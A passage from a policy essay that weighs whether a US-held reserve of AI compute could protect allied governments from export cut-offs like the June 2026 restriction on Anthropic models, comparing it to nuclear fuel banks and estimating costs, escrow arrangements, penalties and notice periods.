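The legal basis for the June letter was weak in places. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law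 requires for controls on emerging technology. A company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

Such doubts could help the customers of a private cloud company, but they would do little for an ally that depended on a government reserve, because the government, as owner, could refuse a request without an export rule. Officials could leave the request unanswered, as they can with a request for uranium.

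### How quickly a refusal hurts

India had years to react when the United States turned against supplying Tarapur, and it had arranged for French fuel by the time American supplies ended. A 19-day halt in deliveries would not shut down any reactor in the EU, where power companies hold about two years' stock of fuel.

Anthropic's customers lost the two models within hours. Most had substitutes, because the directive did not cover the company's older models and other companies' services still ran. A hospital whose software can already call a second provider's model could probably switch in a day. Organisations that defend computer networks were worse off, because Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

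Foreign customers had lost permission to use a model, though no data centre had failed and no chips were missing. A reserve of accelerators would not have helped any of them. A useful reserve would have to include models as well as machines, already installed and tested.

Washington's promise would be least credible for the newest models, because those are the ones that worry its security officials. It would be more credible for models one generation old, since the directive did not affect any of them. An older model is probably good enough for summarising medical notes or answering taxpayers' questions, but it would be a poor backup for defending a power grid against attackers who may have something better.

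### Who comes first

American policy on which countries may buy AI chips has changed often. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Nearly all other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with some ways to get more. The capped group included Switzerland and two NATO members, Poland and Portugal.

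The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. It said the rule "stifled American innovation" and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that this could be anything from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls aimed only at places where smugglers operate. By June 2026 the department had not published a replacement and was not enforcing the old rule, according to Malay Mail (2026).

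The reversal helped Poland, but a country that had planned its data centres around the January ranking would have had to plan again in May, without knowing what would come next. If a reserve's eligibility list followed a ranking like this, an ally could lose its cover between one annual payment and the next.

Commerce has since moved towards trusting named organisations instead of whole countries. In July 2026 it put the United Arab Emirates in a group of countries that can normally receive controlled exports more easily, but limited the easier access to government agencies and companies on a published list, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026) explains. A supplier could similarly approve hospitals and ministries in advance to use a compute reserve. That would save time in an emergency, provided officials could not remove them from the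 list after the emergency began.

In 2025 some senators tried to give American buyers legal priority for advanced chips. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required chip companies to certify, before selling such chips to China or another country of concern, that they had offered them to American customers first and that no American customers were still waiting for earlier orders. The Senate included the act in its defence bill in October. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed it, and negotiators for the two chambers left it out of the final law in December.

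The bill covered only sales to adversaries, so it would not have put allies behind American buyers. But it would have given only Americans the right to buy those chips first, so a German or Japanese buyer waiting for the same chips would have had no claim on them. A small change to the text would have extended the requirement to all exports, including those to allies.

Other decisions and laws also suggest that American users would come before allies. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. RUSI describes the executive order of 2 June as letting the government examine the most capable new models before any "trusted partner" does. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make American companies fill government orders ahead of others, so an ally might lose its contractual priority in a war. The AFS began as an offer to foreign countries but now serves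 American buyers more easily than foreign ones.

### What allied governments concluded

Allied leaders had worried about depending on American technology before the withdrawal. In June 2025 Denmark's digital ministry announced it would start replacing Microsoft's office software. At a summit in Berlin that November, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany called for Europe to rely less on American and Chinese technology. According to CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026), which reported from a summit in New Delhi in February, India's government wants assured access to AI without depending too much on other countries.

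After 12 June the complaints became more specific. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes Carney as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". The Grenada Chronicle reported that Macron told the other G7 leaders the American reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist". Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technological sovereignty, spoke of "another wake-up call". *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) counts about 135 publicly funded projects for national AI in 46 countries.

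Some of this was ordinary industrial policy. The EU had launched its programme for technological sovereignty before the ban, and politicians who want to fund local data centres have a reason to stress the danger of relying on foreign ones. Carney also linked the episode to his wider push to diversify trade, including a goal of doubling Canada's non-US exports within a decade. Their statements are good evidence that allied governments will spend money on alternatives, but weaker evidence of how likely they think another cut-off is.

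None of them publicly asked for a guaranteed American reserve. Britain asked for an exemption, the G7 discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", and the others talked about using more suppliers or building their own systems. A reserve held by the United States would give them more capacity, but from the supplier they had just come to doubt.

### Moving the machines or the models abroad

An ally could ask to have the reserve on its own territory, where the chips would keep working if the supplier stopped exports. If one accelerator in ten failed each year and nobody replaced any, 73% would still be running after three years. A refusal to export more would take effect slowly, as it does for a reactor with fuel in its core.

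The ally would have to own the machines, or at least control them. Commerce based the June directive on nationality rather than location, so an American company running a data centre in Frankfurt would have had to cut off its German customers as well.

Local ownership also gives up the savings from pooling. On the previous section's assumptions, an ally would pay $65 million a year, after rental income, for 10,000 accelerators of its own, compared with $13 million for a tenth of a shared pool. It would therefore pay roughly $52 million more each year to stop depending on Washington's decision. If the ten allies put the pool in one of their countries, they would keep the savings, but the other nine would depend on the host, much as users of the fuel bank in Kazakhstan depend on Kazakhstan.

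CNAS (2026) argues that putting data centres in the customer's country can make a service less resilient, and that governments should define sovereignty as "continuity under crisis". It also argues that American companies can offer resilience that domestic alternatives typically cannot. The argument is strong for fires, floods and attacks, because a provider with sites on several continents can move the work. But if the provider's own government orders it to stop serving a customer, that customer loses access to all the sites at once.

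Instead of machines, the supplier could store a copy of the model abroad. An independent escrow agent would hold the weights and release them to the ally if the service stopped. The ally would still need accelerators to run them.

The escrow agent would face a legal problem. Lutnick's licensing rules covered transfers of a model between or within foreign countries, so the American government claims authority over copies already abroad. The Harvard essay doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export but accepts that handing over the weights probably does. American officials would therefore have a better legal argument against an escrow agent than they had against Anthropic's foreign customers. An agent with no business or assets in the United States might release the weights anyway, but a developer would hesitate to trust such an agent with its most valuable property.

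Developers and officials are also unlikely to allow a copy of a model like Mythos 5 abroad. They might allow an older model, and allies would again find that promise easier to believe.

Open-weight models need no escrow, because an ally can already keep its own copy. CNAS reports that many foreign markets favour such models because they reduce dependence on one seller. Anthropic reproduced the Amazon findings with models including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its main models. For that task, at least, an ally could have done without either American model, though some governments would not want to run Chinese software in a ministry or a hospital.

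### What Microsoft promised Europe

Microsoft has gone further than any government. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Microsoft offered to write this into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use the code to keep services running if it lost in court.

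The Swiss copies are the most useful part, since they do not depend on anyone's goodwill during a crisis. The promise to go to court is less useful, because Microsoft would presumably have to obey a valid order until a judge suspended it. Anthropic complied with the June directive the same day, even though it publicly disagreed with it. Courts can sometimes suspend an order within days, but judges tend to be cautious when a government cites national security.

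Microsoft's promise can also cover only what the company owns. Its cloud offers models from other developers, including Anthropic, and a Swiss copy of Microsoft's code would not have brought back Fable 5. Microsoft made the commitment to protect its ordinary European business. A government that owned a reserve, by contrast, would have to promise to resist its own orders.

### Outside release, penalties and notice

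At Angarsk, the International Atomic Energy Agency decides when to release Russian uranium, and Russia has agreed to deliver it. The United States could give an outside body the same role for a compute reserve. No such body exists for AI, but the allies could set one up with published criteria for releasing compute.

The arrangement would be weaker for compute than for uranium. Once the supplier hands over a cylinder of uranium at St Petersburg, it cannot easily take it back. Compute has to be supplied continuously, so the supplier could agree to a release and end it a few days later. The outside body would need to control the machines throughout the emergency. In practice it would have to run the data centre itself, on land where the host government has promised not to interfere. Kazakhstan made that kind of promise for the fuel bank, but the plant there only has to guard 60 cylinders, while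 a data centre needs power, repairs, new software and up-to-date models.

Financial penalties are easier to arrange. Suppose that a refusal had closed a reserve of 10,000 accelerators to an ally for 19 days. At $2 an hour, a refund of the rent would come to

10,000 × 24 × 19 × $2 = $9.1 million

The pool makes sense only for an ally that would lose more than $130 million in six weeks without it, or $59 million in 19 days, so a refund would cover less than a sixth of the damage. A useful penalty would have to be based on the ally's loss. American agencies generally cannot promise payments that Congress has not funded, so the United States would have to set the money aside in advance, perhaps with a trustee in another country. The deposit could earn interest, so this would cost little.

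Compensation of this size would not stop an American government that thought its security was at stake. In June, officials accepted the disruption of a product that Anthropic had supplied to hundreds of millions of people. A penalty would work more as insurance, giving the ally money to buy a replacement if one was for sale, though its hospitals would still lose the service.

A notice period might do more. The supplier could agree to give, say, 90 days' warning before withdrawing anything already in the reserve, so an ally would have some of the time that India had. Officials would insist on an exception for emergencies, and in June they would have used it. The exception would matter less if the reserve held only older models and ordinary machine time, because the government would find it hard to call either a sudden danger.

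Congress could also limit the government's freedom by law. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with public disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override. Kessler himself expects more rules on releases. If the government had to publish its grounds for a restriction, allies would at least know what might lead to their losing access. But a law made for American companies and voters need not give foreign governments any rights, and Congress can change it, as India found when the terms for Tarapur changed in 1978.

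### Revenue, alliances and partial cover

Defenders of a supplier-held reserve can point out that the June cut-off was short. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that the heads of American technology companies, including Nvidia and Adobe, were pressing the administration to restore access. The administration also has reason to be seen as reliable, because it is trying to persuade the same countries to buy American AI. When it relented, it lifted the controls for every country, not only those it favoured.

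Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, thinks the damage from such episodes lasts. The Obama administration tightened its rules and published more about its practices, but European courts still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. That experience should make the government slow to repeat the June ban. But the administration that imposed the ban was a year into its own export campaign and could easily have foreseen the cost to American companies. Its wish for revenue and good relations seems to have shortened the cut-off but not prevented it.

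The better defence of a supplier-held reserve is that allies face risks other than political refusal. A data centre can burn down, a provider can go bankrupt and chips can run short. In those cases Washington has no quarrel with the ally and would gain some goodwill by helping, so the reserve would be useful even if nothing protects the ally against a refusal.

That value can be estimated. Suppose again that an ally expects to lose its AI services for six weeks once in ten years, and let s be the share of those emergencies that would come from an American refusal. The reserve pays out only in the others, so $13 million a year is worth paying if the loss L from one emergency satisfies

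L × (1 − s) ÷ 10 > $13 million

L has to exceed $130 million if there is no risk of refusal, as before, and $260 million if half of the emergencies would be refusals. A country as close to Washington as Britain or Japan might put s at a tenth and find the reserve good value. A country that expects to quarrel with Washington would probably do better to spend the money at home.

Partial cover could do harm if it led an ally to neglect its other safeguards. A government that closed its own data centres because it had a share in the pool would lose more if Washington refused it access than it would have lost without the reserve. It would also have given Washington a new way to put pressure on it.

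An ally can avoid this by dividing the job. It could rely on the American pool for accidents and keep machines of its own for the services that cannot stop. The earlier example put hospitals and emergency services at 2,000 accelerators. If the ally rented those out between emergencies on the same terms as the pool, they would cost it

2,000 × 8,760 × $2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = $13 million a year

Including the pool share, the total is $26 million, or 40% of the cost of keeping all 10,000 machines at home. If the supplier refused access, the ally would lose four-fifths of its capacity but keep the part it needs most, as long as the remaining machines run a model that nobody else can switch off.
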